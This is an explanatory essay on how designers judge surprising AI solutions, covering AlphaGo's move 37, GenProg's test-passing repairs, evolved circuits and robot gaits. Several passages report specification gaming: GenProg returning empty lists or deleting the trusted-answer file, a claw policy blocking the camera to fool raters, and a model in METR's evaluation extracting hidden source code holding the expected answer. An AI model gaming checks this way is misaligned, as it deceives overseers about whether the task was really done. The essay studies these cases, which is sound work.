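# When designers change their verdict on a surprising AI solution after it is explained

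## What is judged when an AI solution surprises its designer

Many methods in artificial intelligence work by search. A designer, the person or team whose intention the task should express, sets the task and a way of scoring attempts. The program then tries many solutions and keeps the ones that score well. The designer does not write the solutions and often cannot predict them, so some are surprising, and the first verdict on a surprising solution sometimes changes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Go players suspected that a move by the program AlphaGo in 2016 was an operator's mistake, and later came to admire it. GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by imitating biological evolution, once produced a repair for a faulty sorting routine that made it return an empty list every time.

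A designer who changes their mind about a surprising AI solution has normally first learned that it won, that it passed, why it works, or why the rules allow it. Whether the new verdict is evidence that the solution was legitimate depends on what the designer was judging and what they knew at the time.

GenProg starts from a buggy program and a suite of tests. It makes altered copies of the program, runs each copy against the tests, breeds further copies from those that pass the most, and stops when one passes them all. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort. Researchers wrote tests that checked whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg produced a version that bypassed the sorting code and returned nothing.

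A correct sorting routine must return exactly the numbers it was given, in ascending order. The tests checked only the order, and an empty list passes because it has no numbers that could be out of order.

GenProg did this often enough that one of its developers collected the cases. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, lists a web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which send data to the server. The team's five tests mostly fetched pages, and GenProg closed the hole by removing POST. With a sixth test, GenProg produced a high-quality repair, and more tests also improved its repair of the sorting program. More tests make bad repairs less likely but can't rule them out. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective by GenProg's developers, point out that tests are partial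 by nature, so one can always build a program that passes them but fails the full specification, which nobody has written down.

### Two definitions that lean on the designer

The sorting repair is a case of specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The related term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a training method of that name, uses the term for an agent that gets high reward "in a way the system designer would not want if they understood". Dharna and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. Under either term, an exploit is a solution that scores well through a flaw in the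 task, the test or the simulator.

Both definitions refer to something in the designer's mind, and a formal definition does not remove this reference. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) restates the first formal definition, which compares the proxy reward that the system optimises with the "true" reward that stands for what the designer wants. The proxy is unhackable if raising the expected return on the proxy can never lower the expected return on the true reward. This definition is precise and useful for proving things about pairs of reward functions, but it takes the true reward as given. For the sorting program, the proxy is the number of tests passed, and the true reward is whatever the researchers would have checked if they had thought of it.

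The two informal wordings can also disagree. "Intended outcome" refers to what the designer had in mind when setting the task, while "would not want if they understood" refers to what the designer would want after learning more. For example, in one study Le Goues and colleagues imagined GenProg patching a live web server, with no human involved, against an attack on a text-replacement function. One patch closed the hole but also disabled the replacement of single characters, which nobody intended. When the team replayed historical traffic, the share of PHP requests (those that the server's scripts handled) whose results differed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. A designer who understood all this might well keep the patch, particularly if the vulnerability was severe and no operator was at hand. The patch misses the intended outcome on a strict reading of the first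 wording, but it may not count as a hack under the second.

Endorsement on reflection is the approval a designer gives, or would give, after understanding what the system did and thinking it over. The phrase "if they understood" refers to this kind of approval. It is attractive as a test of legitimacy because it lets a designer welcome a solution they would never have thought of, but it is incomplete. Somebody has to decide when to ask the designer and what to tell them first, and the designer's answer can depend on both. For example, the researchers approve of the new sorting program when they are told only that it passes every test, but not when they are shown one of its outputs.

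A designer who fully understands a surprising solution may still not settle on a verdict, because they can have two purposes. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over. They write that this is a good sign for a researcher testing whether a learning algorithm can find a way to get high reward. For someone who wants stacked blocks it is a failure, though both people understand what the arm did. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block and the admired Go move on one spectrum of unexpected solutions, and they concede that they have no objective way to tell the desirable ones from the rest.

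### Four moments at which to take a verdict

A verdict at first sight is the judgement a designer makes on seeing the solution, before knowing its result or hearing any explanation. The verdict after the result comes once the score or outcome is known. Approval after explanation comes once someone, possibly the AI system itself, has said why the solution works or why it is allowed. The verdict after an independent check follows a test whose result depends on neither the explanation nor the score that the system optimised. Nobody recorded all four judgements for the sorting program, but they are easy to reconstruct.

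| Moment | What the designer has to go on | Likely verdict on the empty list |
|---|---|---|
| At first sight | The altered code, or a blank where numbers should be | Rejection, because it looks broken |
| After the result | The test score | Approval, because every test passes |
| After an explanation | An account of why it passes, or why the tests allow it | Open: it depends on the account |
| After an independent check | A new test, such as whether every input number is in the output | Rejection |

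A designer who stops at the second row wrongly approves the solution. Stopping at the first row leads to the right verdict, but only because the solution looks broken. That is a poor reason, since the Go move also looked broken to people.

Real cases are less orderly. Lehman and colleagues report that in 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for simulated heavy bombers. Their scores alone justified approval, but they were suspiciously good, and they differed greatly in how they braked the aircraft. After finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, Feldt suspected the physics simulator. The evolved programs were calling for forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's storage and rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no stress on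 the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so the programs received a perfect score. Examining the force calculation overturned the verdict, which no further run of the same simulation could have done.

The moments differ in what the judge knows, and they need not come in the order of the table. In another case that Lehman and colleagues collected, Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. The layouts scored very high on a standard geological criterion, which delighted the experimenters. But the layouts were chaotic heaps of polyhedral rocks, and an expert who looked at them said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could take them for a solution. The experimenters judged after the result, and the expert then judged more or less at first sight. The expert's judgment was an independent check because the score did not use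 the expert's knowledge of what rock looks like.

A check on a solution can easily fail to be independent of the measure that was optimised. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which people watched clips of a simulated robot claw and chose the one that came closer to the goal of grasping an object. Their choices trained the robot, which learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping. The training optimised the raters' approval at first sight, so a second opinion from the same camera angle would have been useless. The experimenters added visual cues that helped the raters judge depth. One of Weimer's GenProg stories shows the same problem. The tests compared the program's output with a file of trusted answers, and the evolved "fix" deleted the file and printed nothing. Running those tests again would have produced another pass.

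For program repair, researchers now have several checks that are independent of the score. Le Goues and colleagues mention tests held back from the repair tool, newly generated tests and fuzzing (feeding a program masses of unusual inputs), usually alongside a comparison by hand with a human developer's fix. They think that comparison is probably too strict, since it can require more than the designer needs. GenProg once repaired a fault in OpenLDAP, a directory server, by deleting a buggy loop that checked very large request tags. The deletion limited tags to 127 or below, which the developers' fix did not do. But the software defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice.

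### Three questions inside one verdict

"I was wrong about that solution" can mean at least three things. The designer may have changed their mind about whether it works, whether it was permitted or intended, or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

The verdict on Feldt's aircraft software changed only on whether it worked. The programs seemed to brake the aircraft but did not. The verdict on the Go move changed the other way, from a move that seemed not to work to one that did, and its legality was never in doubt.

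Whether a model was allowed to use a method can by itself decide the verdict on its solution. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard practice, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an uncertainty range from 13 to 11,400. METR regards none of these figures as robust. All three estimates come from the same runs and differ in how they treat passes that the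 model obtained by means it was not supposed to use.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows, in place of a solution "within the expected evaluation constraints". This definition depends partly on what is expected, which the task description may not spell out. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) observes that a description in ordinary language tells an agent what to do without listing every action that is permitted or forbidden, which leaves a grey area. Lehman and colleagues report that an evolutionary algorithm once produced a lens system that met every formal requirement and beat two supposedly optimal families of designs by a factor of two. One of its lenses was over 20 metres thick, which nobody can have intended.

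In the grey area, a later verdict is hard to interpret. A designer who says afterwards that a shortcut was fine may be reporting a view they held all along but never wrote down, or may be deciding on the spot, and may not know which. If they already held the view, their approval is evidence about what the task allowed. If they are deciding on the spot, they are making a new rule, which is reasonable enough for the next run but cannot show that the solution was within the task when the system produced it.

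Whether a solution was foreseeable is a question more about people than about the solution. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. Readers of the empty-list case will probably feel that somebody should have seen it coming. Weimer now advises people who write tests to ask whether a program that is empty, loops forever or always crashes could pass them. This advice sounds obvious, but the team learned it only after a solution surprised them. Deciding in retrospect that a solution was predictable doesn't tell a designer whether it works or whether the task allowed it.

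Outcome bias is a separate tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. It can lead a designer to conclude that a solution was a sound choice because it worked, and then that it was allowed. An explanation of why a solution worked can likewise be mistaken for a reason to accept it. GenProg's repair passed because an empty list has no elements out of order. That explanation is true and complete, but it gives no reason to think that anyone wanted a sorting program that throws away its input.

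## AlphaGo's move 37

Onlookers thought AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol was an operator's mistake. The game of Go was played in Seoul on 10 March 2016. Lee, a South Korean professional, had won 18 world championships. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, had built AlphaGo. The program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. Almost everyone in the Go world still expected Lee to win the match comfortably, but he lost the first game.

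In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. According to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Google's running record of the match, the players followed Chinese rules, and White received 7.5 points for moving second. Each side had two hours, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. AlphaGo played Black in the second game.

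### A stone on the fifth line

Players count lines from the edge of the board. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) quotes a saying that the fourth line gives influence, the third gives territory and the second gives only defeat. Influence is the effect of stones on the area around them, which may or may not become territory later. In a shoulder hit, a player puts a stone diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre. This presses the opponent towards the edge, where they get territory, while the attacker gets influence over the centre. Players normally do this to a stone on the third line, so the shoulder hit lands on the fourth, and according to the saying both sides get something reasonable.

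Lee had just placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo, playing Black, placed its stone diagonally next to it, on the fifth line. Conventional teaching discouraged this because White could now push along the fourth line and take a wider strip of territory, while Black would get only some influence in the middle in return. Baker and Fan say of a comparable exchange in another AlphaGo game that players usually avoid accepting a certain loss for an uncertain gain.

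Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, was commentating on the English-language broadcast. He put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, because he thought someone had relayed the wrong move. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written between the second and third games, adds that he suggested a more normal move further down the board, to support Black's stones at the lower right. The blogger, watching live, at first thought AlphaGo had played like a beginner.

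In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread that emeraldemon started that day, one member had seen comments that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at a move and rated it fourth or fifth grade on the nine-grade professional scale. This is hearsay, and the member was not certain that the comments were about move 37. Another member replied that the professional Takemiya would approve of the move, as he had pressed opponents from even higher up when building a large centre.

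Fan Hui was by then advising DeepMind. Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a machine transcript of the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, includes his reaction. The move shocked him. He said humans would never play it because it is bad, though he added that "we don't know why". As he kept looking, his view shifted, and he began to ask why AlphaGo should not play there. Then he found a reason: the new stone made all of Black's earlier stones work together, like a network. The film gives no timing for this change of mind, and it was released after the match result was widely known.

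Lee was out smoking when AlphaGo played move 37, but some retellings, including the one in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, say he left his chair because of the move. The same post says he took more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes to reply, whereas Fan Hui says in the film that he took more than 12. A minute or two would have been normal. Lee did not push along the fourth line, although the teaching would suggest it. He felt he had to defend the area north of the new stone.

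Lee resigned at move 211. He was in his last overtime period and, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016), a few points behind. By that evening Redmond was praising the "great beauty" of AlphaGo's opening. Lee says in the film that he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but that he now found it creative.

### What "one in ten thousand" measured

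After the match, a Google post stated that move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". This figure comes from a different part of the program than AlphaGo's win rate. It is easy to mistake for a chance of winning, particularly since AlphaGo's developers watched the win rate on their screens during the games.

A member of the DeepMind team explained AlphaGo's three parts on air during the game. The first is the policy network, which the team trained to imitate human players. For a board position *s* and a possible move *a*, it gives the probability *p(a | s)* that a human would play *a*. The second, the value network, estimates *v(s)*, the probability of winning from position *s*. The third, a tree search, follows each move the policy network suggests through many possible continuations and uses the value network to evaluate the positions it reaches. AlphaGo plays the move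 that comes out best in this search.

Before the search, *p* for move 37 was one in 10,000. We can't infer *v* from this number. If the search had found a one in 10,000 chance of winning after move 37, AlphaGo would have played a different move.

The probability is still far below chance. A Go player usually has about 200 moves to choose from, as Banks (2016) noted in a report written during the match, so someone picking at random would choose any particular one about once in 200 tries. The policy network put the chance that a human player would choose move 37 at a fiftieth of that. This estimate implies that people would avoid the move, which fits what the commentators said about it.

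According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, AlphaGo's original training games came from strong amateurs on internet Go servers. The figure is therefore best read as an estimate of how often players like these, rather than humans in general, would choose the move. It is weaker evidence about Lee, or about a professional with Takemiya's tastes.

Redmond gave the American Go E-Journal an early version of the story on the rest day after the game. He said one of the programmers had "dug into the files" and found that the possibility of playing the move was about one in 10,000. The move had been at the edge of AlphaGo's search, he said, and became its first choice after the analysis of variations. He added that he still did not really understand the mechanics. The low number described human players, and AlphaGo chose the move despite it because of the search, though Redmond's wording could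 suggest that AlphaGo itself had been very unlikely to play it.

### What the designers could see

Commentators and players changed their verdict on move 37 in public. Unlike them, AlphaGo's designers could look inside the program. In Coconote's transcript, a DeepMind researcher describes looking up the one in 10,000 figure after hearing that hardly any professional would have chosen the move. The figure matched the professionals' view that the move was unusual, but it didn't show whether they were right to think it bad.

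Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said after the game that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from about the midway point, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (American Go E-Journal, 2016) also reports that he was pleased with AlphaGo's surprising and beautiful moves, "according to the commentators". So the designers could use AlphaGo's win estimate to follow how the game was going, but Hassabis relied on the commentators to judge individual moves, and their opinion had just changed.

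The win estimate was not an independent check either, because AlphaGo chooses its moves by that estimate. A high value after move 37 mostly reflects how the program chose the move. The team also knew that the estimate could be badly wrong. In the weeks before the match, Fan Hui had found positions in which AlphaGo was "delusional", as one team member put it, and rated dead groups of stones as alive or living groups as dead. The developers ran out of time to fix this before they flew to Seoul.

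In March 2016 there was no better judge of the games than AlphaGo itself. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* raises the question of who else could settle the matter if commentators thought that Lee had been ahead and AlphaGo's figures put AlphaGo ahead. In September DeepMind published detailed commentaries on the match by Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. According to the American Go E-Journal (2016), they included AlphaGo's real-time assessments. The commentaries gave players much more information, but it still came from AlphaGo and from people who had studied AlphaGo's numbers.

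### A stronger program looks at the game

Programs that later overtook AlphaGo made it possible to check the move independently. One of them is KataGo, which anyone can download. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made another exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. KataGo learned separately from AlphaGo, so this is good evidence that the move was sound and the first verdict was wrong.

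KataGo's main developer, himself an expert amateur player, has since given a more reserved assessment of the move's importance. Before any search, a recent KataGo network gives move 37 a probability of about 25 per cent, which makes it an obvious candidate. AlphaGo's policy network gave it only 0.01 per cent, and the program needed search to recognise its value. However, the two percentages measure different things. AlphaGo's policy network estimated what strong amateurs would do, while KataGo's reflects what the program has learned from playing itself. The 2,500-fold difference therefore doesn't show how much better the move became or how much more likely people became to play it.

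The developer also reports that modern programs' evaluation of the position hardly changes over move 37 and the two or three moves around it. Both players had other options that were about as good, and Lee's reply was fine. This is compatible with the AI Sensei result, since a program can rank one move first and rate several others almost as highly.

A few years after the match, DeepMind's Hassabis and Fan Hui were both praising move 37 in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, which accompanied a 2019 exhibition. Hassabis calls it "the critical move that helped AlphaGo win the game" and speaks of its decisive role. Fan Hui calls it a moment of inspiration and says no experienced human would ever have played it. The praise for its originality holds up reasonably well, since the best players watching did not expect it, but the claim that it was decisive does not.

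Commentators at the time gave other reasons for Lee's defeat. Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game and then played "a few slack moves". Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean professional of the highest rank, blamed mistakes in overtime, according to Google's record of the match. The British Go Association pointed to some middle-game play in the centre. On any of these accounts, move 37 would be a good move, but AlphaGo would have won later and for other reasons. The move may have contributed indirectly by unsettling Lee and using up his time, since he ended the game in overtime with little time to think. But a bad move could have had the same effect if it looked strange enough.

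So the later praise did exaggerate the move's role in the game by calling it decisive. This was a smaller error than the first verdict, which seriously misjudged a sound move as a beginner's mistake.

### Lee's move 78

Three days later Lee won the fourth game, and commentators gave much of the credit to his move 78, a stone wedged into Black's position in the centre. According to the Google post, this move too had a one in 10,000 chance of coming from a human player. Nobody in the film calls it an error. In Coconote's transcript, commentators hope for a "magic move" while Lee thinks, and they are delighted when he plays the wedge. One says how cool it would be "if that works". Redmond called the move really brilliant that day and said it had enabled Lee to win.

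AlphaGo assigned the two moves the same low probability, so rarity cannot explain why move 37 met with disbelief and move 78 with applause. Part of the explanation is that move 78 was a tactical move in the middle of a fight, and a strong player could see its purpose at once. There was no such fight around move 37. KataGo's developer notes that there were no critical tactics to work out and that the shapes that would follow were obvious. The difficulty was judging whether those shapes would be worth having 50 or 100 moves later. Another part is that Lee was famous for inventive fighting and had the support of the people in the room, whereas AlphaGo had not yet earned enough trust for people to assume that its strange moves were good.

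Instant praise is not necessarily more accurate than praise that comes after a reversal. According to Google's record, AlphaGo answered Lee's wedge at move 78 with a mistake at move 79. If move 79 was a mistake, AlphaGo had a better reply, and Lee's win shows only that the wedge worked against the reply AlphaGo chose. The commentators recognised the kind of move Lee played at 78 but not the kind AlphaGo played at 37. They had no more proof that move 78 was sound than they'd had that move 37 was unsound.

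AlphaGo's play after the wedge also shows how little people can tell from a strange move at first sight. A commentator said he was not sure what AlphaGo was trying to do, much as people had said about move 37 three days before. This time, the developers in the control room watched the win rate collapse and concluded that the program had made a mistake.

### The result, the explanation and the player's record

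Nobody asked whether AlphaGo was allowed to play move 37. The rules of Go define the legal moves and how to count the board, and the higher count wins. A speaker in the film remarks that a beginner knows what is allowed but has no clue what to do. Redmond suspected that the people relaying the moves had made a mistake, until they confirmed that the stone was in the right place. After that, the only open question was whether the move was good.

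This makes the case very different from GenProg's sorting program, whose tests covered only part of what the researchers wanted. In Go, the final count is the whole goal. Blay's *Some questions after move 37*, a blog post from the week of the match, suggests one possible gap. People tend to think of winning as winning by a lot, but AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin, which Blay regards as an unexpected interpretation of its goal. That interpretation fits the rules, which count a half-point win as a full win. DeepMind's team knew about this behaviour and explained it to viewers during the game.

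Blay uses the same point to suggest a less impressive explanation for move 37: AlphaGo may already have been confident of winning and could have won with any of several moves. The timing counts against this, because Hassabis dated AlphaGo's confidence to the middle of the game, well after move 37.

Some of the reversal came before the game's result, when commentators had no real explanation of the move and AlphaGo had given none. They went from calling it a mistake to calling it original and exciting, and one admitted that he did not know whether it was good or bad. They did know that AlphaGo had beaten Lee, a champion, the day before, so it was reasonable to give its odd move a second look.

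People quickly supplied explanations. Fan Hui described a network of stones, and Kierulf (2016) published another explanation the same day in *AlphaGo Don't Care*. Kierulf wrote that AlphaGo had made a small threat at move 15, which professionals would normally save for much later, and added a stone at move 29. The shoulder hit then made "the whole thing work" and also gained ten points of territory. This account is specific and may well be right, but Kierulf was writing after the win and could have told a similar story about a move that was slightly worse than the alternatives. The original objection was that the move gave away too much territory, and showing that a stone works well with its neighbours does not show that the gain exceeds that loss.

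KataGo's developer doubts that words can explain the move. He thinks it rests on an overall feeling for which positions are preferable, and that it would be hard to give a real explanation that did more than stop people's curiosity. Professionals who would now find the move natural have mostly changed their intuition by playing and getting feedback from programs, and only a little through reasons they could state. If he is right, the early explanations made players comfortable with a verdict they could not yet check.

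AlphaGo's win probably did most to turn guarded interest into admiration. If Lee had not played his slack moves and had won from the position that Redmond thought promising, move 37 would have been just as good, but it is hard to believe that Hassabis would have presented it as a symbol of machine creativity. He sensibly says in the exhibition that an original move is truly creative only if it is also effective. He then takes the win as proof that the move was effective, which is outcome bias, because the result of one 211-move game is very weak evidence of the quality of any single move. KataGo's analysis is much better evidence because it would have been the same if Lee had won.

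### "Move 37" as a label

"Move 37" became a general term almost at once. Within days of the game, Blay wondered whether people would come to talk about the move as they talked about a famous move by the chess computer Deep Blue. Blay already used the plural, asking whether doctors would trust a medical system with these "move 37s" or assume it had made a mistake when they had no idea why it recommended a treatment. People now use "move 37" as shorthand for any creative and highly effective idea from an AI system that no human would have considered. Farquhar and colleagues discuss the move in their paper on MONA. KataGo's developer thinks the original move is not the best example of such an idea, though not a terrible one. Programs have since surprised professionals with moves that changed human play far more.

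The match also changed how players responded to later strange moves. Zhou Ruiyang, whom Baker and Fan quote, felt that no move was impossible to play any more. This benefited Go because players tried moves their teachers had ruled out, but it also made errors harder to recognise. When AlphaGo played an odd move early in the fifth game, it looked like a mistake but "could have been a creative and effective new move", according to Google's report. Redmond thought AlphaGo's move 48 in that game looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4.

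Someone who calls a surprising solution a "move 37" has already decided that it is good. The term refers to a move that turned out well, and there is no equivalent term for the moves AlphaGo played after Lee's wedge, which puzzled the commentators in the same way but lost the game. People who use the term also assume that the solution was allowed. The rules of Go settle which moves are allowed, but a loosely worded task may leave this unclear.

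The label also implies that a trustworthy verdict will arrive in time. AlphaGo's game ended the same afternoon, the rules determined the winner, and three years later a stronger program could try alternatives from the same position. Blay's doctors would have none of these checks. They would have to choose the treatment before seeing any result, they could treat the patient only once, and they could not tell from a good recovery whether the recommendation had been sound.

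## Programs and robots first taken for errors

Babak Hodjat was trying out EC-Star, a platform that spreads an evolutionary search over many computers, when the search produced a set of rules that looked too small to do the job. Lehman and colleagues report that the experimenters suspected an exploit. The task had a limited number of cases, so the team could test the rules on every possible input, whereas nobody in 2016 could check move 37 against every way the game might have continued. They expected to find a bug in how the score was calculated, but the rules passed every case, which confused them. They then went through the code and found that the rules relied on the order in which EC-Star's logic engine evaluated them.

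### A rule set that seemed too small

The task was a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of several signals. Each input is 0 or 1. The data bits are the signals, and the address bits together give the number of the data bit to pass on. Two address bits, A1 and A0, can select among four data bits, D0 to D3, which makes six inputs in total. At address 10, binary for two, the output must equal D2, whatever the other three data bits are. Six inputs have 2^6 = 64 possible settings, so a complete test has 64 cases.

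Liang, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2023), in *Asynchronous Evolution of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, ran EC-Star on a larger multiplexer with three address bits and eight data bits. They call multiplexer functions difficult to learn but easy to check. This one has only 2,048 cases, but there are 2^2048 different functions of its 11 inputs, a number with more than 600 digits. Each rule in their system lists conditions on the inputs and the data bit to output when those conditions hold.

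A made-up example for the six-input version shows how the order of the rules can save conditions.

| Address (A1 A0) | Output | Conditions if the order doesn't matter | Conditions if the engine reads from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | D3 | A1 = 1 and A0 = 1 | A1 = 1 and A0 = 1 |
| 10 | D2 | A1 = 1 and A0 = 0 | A1 = 1 |
| 01 | D1 | A1 = 0 and A0 = 1 | A0 = 1 |
| 00 | D0 | A1 = 0 and A0 = 0 | A1 = 0 |

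The longer rules need eight conditions because they spell out the whole address, so only one rule ever applies and their order doesn't matter. The shorter rules need five, provided the engine stops at the first rule that applies. The second short rule doesn't have to require that A0 is 0, because the rule above it has already handled the cases where both address bits are 1. Both sets get all 64 cases right.

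Hodjat's evolved rules do not appear in the collection, and his team was puzzled by the number of rules, whereas the example reduces only the number of conditions. But the principle is the one Lehman and colleagues describe: the rules relied partly on unwritten conditions implied by the order of evaluation.

The rules passed the complete test before anyone on the team knew why they worked, so no explanation could have influenced the result. The explanation would not have been enough without the test. Swapping the first two short rules in the table makes the set output D2 instead of D3 at address 11. Those two bits are equal in half of the cases at that address, so the faulty set still passes 56 of the 64 cases. Both sets rely on the order of their rules, so someone who heard only that explanation might have approved either one.

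How much the complete test added depends on how the search had scored the rules. Shahrzad and Hodjat (2015) compared full evaluation of candidates on one machine with partial evaluation spread over many machines in *Tackling the Boolean Multiplexer Function Using a Highly Distributed Genetic Programming System*. If the surprising run used partial evaluation, the test covered cases that the score had left out. If it used full evaluation, the test could only catch a mistake in the scoring code, but that was what the team suspected.

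A list of all the cases also fully defines a multiplexer's correct output, so Hodjat's test had no gap like the one that allowed GenProg's empty list to pass.

### Shortcuts that depend on their surroundings

Testing every input shows only that the rules work in the system used for the test. If someone copied the five-condition rules to a system that reads them from the bottom up, address 01 would give D0 and address 11 would give D1, so the set would fail 16 of the 64 cases. The eight-condition rules would work in both systems. A designer who wanted a compact program for EC-Star has no reason to object to the shorter set, but one who planned to build the rules into a circuit where they all act at once would have to restore the missing conditions.

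In 2023, DeepMind presented AlphaDev, a program that searches for shorter sorting routines. One of its shortcuts looks like a mistake, as DeepMind said, because it too depends on context. Part of the routine has to find the smallest of three numbers, min(A, B, C), but AlphaDev's version computes only min(A, B), as though a programmer had forgotten C.

At that point, however, an earlier step has guaranteed that B ≤ C, so the smallest of the three numbers must be A or B, and min(A, B, C) = min(A, B). With A = 7, B = 4 and C = 9, both expressions give 4. But if a programmer copied the shortcut to a place where nothing guarantees B ≤ C, it would give the wrong answer whenever C was the smallest number. With A = 7, B = 4 and C = 2, it would return 4 instead of 2.

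The explanation of AlphaDev's step is a proof, so it can justify approving the step by itself. Readers can check each line without trusting AlphaDev or DeepMind, as long as they also confirm from the preceding code that B ≤ C holds there. The rule-order explanation of Hodjat's program describes the kind of shortcut to look for, but readers would still have to work through the rules or the cases to know that the shortcut works.

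Tests can be equally conclusive for some sorting methods, although there are infinitely many lists to sort. Liang and colleagues also evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order. A network that correctly sorts every combination of zeros and ones will sort any list of the same length, so 256 tests are enough to prove that a network with eight inputs works.

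Adrian Thompson used a chip with connections that software can rearrange to evolve a circuit that could tell a high-frequency square wave from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, as he had hoped, but he was surprised when he examined how it worked. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only at the temperature of the lab and used manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. Thompson also disabled the elements that had no connection to the main circuit, assuming they did nothing, and the performance got worse. The circuit was apparently using subtle electromagnetic coupling between its parts.

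Lehman and colleagues list this circuit among the unexpected but valid solutions. It ran on a physical chip and distinguished the two signals, so it would be hard to fault as a demonstration of what evolution can do with real hardware.

A manufacturer who wanted thousands of copies of the circuit would reject it, because it might not work on another chip or in a warmer room. The explanation makes the circuit more impressive, but it also shows why the circuit shouldn't be copied. A designer who approves of it after hearing about the electromagnetic coupling should make clear whether they approve of it as an impressive result or as a design to manufacture.

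Hodjat's rules rely on their order, but this is a milder problem than the one with Thompson's circuit. Anyone who moves the rules can copy the engine exactly along with them, or write out the conditions that the order supplied. Moving the circuit would first require finding out everything it depends on, and Thompson discovered one dependence only by switching off parts that looked idle.

### Robots that looked wrong

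Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could adapt to a broken leg or motor in under two minutes. To prepare it, they evolved a large collection of gaits in simulation. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, recorded how much of the time each foot touched the ground and kept the fastest gait it found for every combination of these values. One combination had all six feet on the ground 0 per cent of the time, and the team thought no gait could achieve it.

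Jeff Clune, who worked on the robot and co-wrote the anecdote collection, described what happened in an interview with Software Engineering Daily (2018). The team had almost left out the impossible combination, but it was easier to keep it in the code. When the study's first author looked at the data, he found a fairly good gait for that combination. He took it for a bug and was dismayed at the thought of rerunning weeks of experiments. Then he watched the video and saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

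The team could tell from the video whether the gait met the condition, but the video showed the same simulation that had produced the score, so it could not show that a real robot would walk the same way. Clune says in the interview that solutions evolved in simulation don't simply work in reality, which is why the project used a second algorithm to adapt them. The team could therefore approve of the elbow gait as a candidate for the robot to try without knowing how well it would work on a real floor.

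Clune says that the robot met "the letter of the law", which is also how he and his co-authors describe solutions that cheat. The gait is not cheating, mainly because of what the collection was for. A robot with damaged legs needs many different ways of moving, and a gait that doesn't use the feet could plausibly help. The same gait would have been useless if the team had wanted a robot to carry a camera on its back.

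Getting round an obstacle is not always easy to distinguish from defeating the purpose of an experiment. In another MAP-Elites experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm to push a small box around clumsily. The search found a way for the arm to hit the box so that the box forced the gripper open and became wedged in it. Lehman and colleagues class this with the discoveries of bugs and say it undermined the experimenters' intent, while they count the elbow gait as legitimate. Yet in both cases the robot did something the researchers had thought its handicap made impossible.

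The doubt about Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici's light-seeking robots was whether they moved efficiently. Each robot had two wheels, two motors and two light sensors. A textbook design by Valentino Braitenberg connects each sensor to the wheel on the opposite side, so that the robot turns towards the light as it drives. Watson and Ficici let evolution set the strength of the connections to see whether it would arrive at the same design. Some robots backed into the light. Others spun towards it in lopsided loops, which looks like a waste of movement.

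The spinning still worked at high motor speeds, at which the textbook robot could not correct its course quickly enough. It also coped better with small hardware differences between the robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners. These advantages, seen in the robots' behaviour, are good reasons to prefer it. Watson and Ficici also found that a very large share of the possible connection strengths produces spinning, while the textbook behaviour needs a delicate balance. This explains why evolution found spinning so easily, but it doesn't show that spinning is better, because a search can find a bad solution easily for the same reason.

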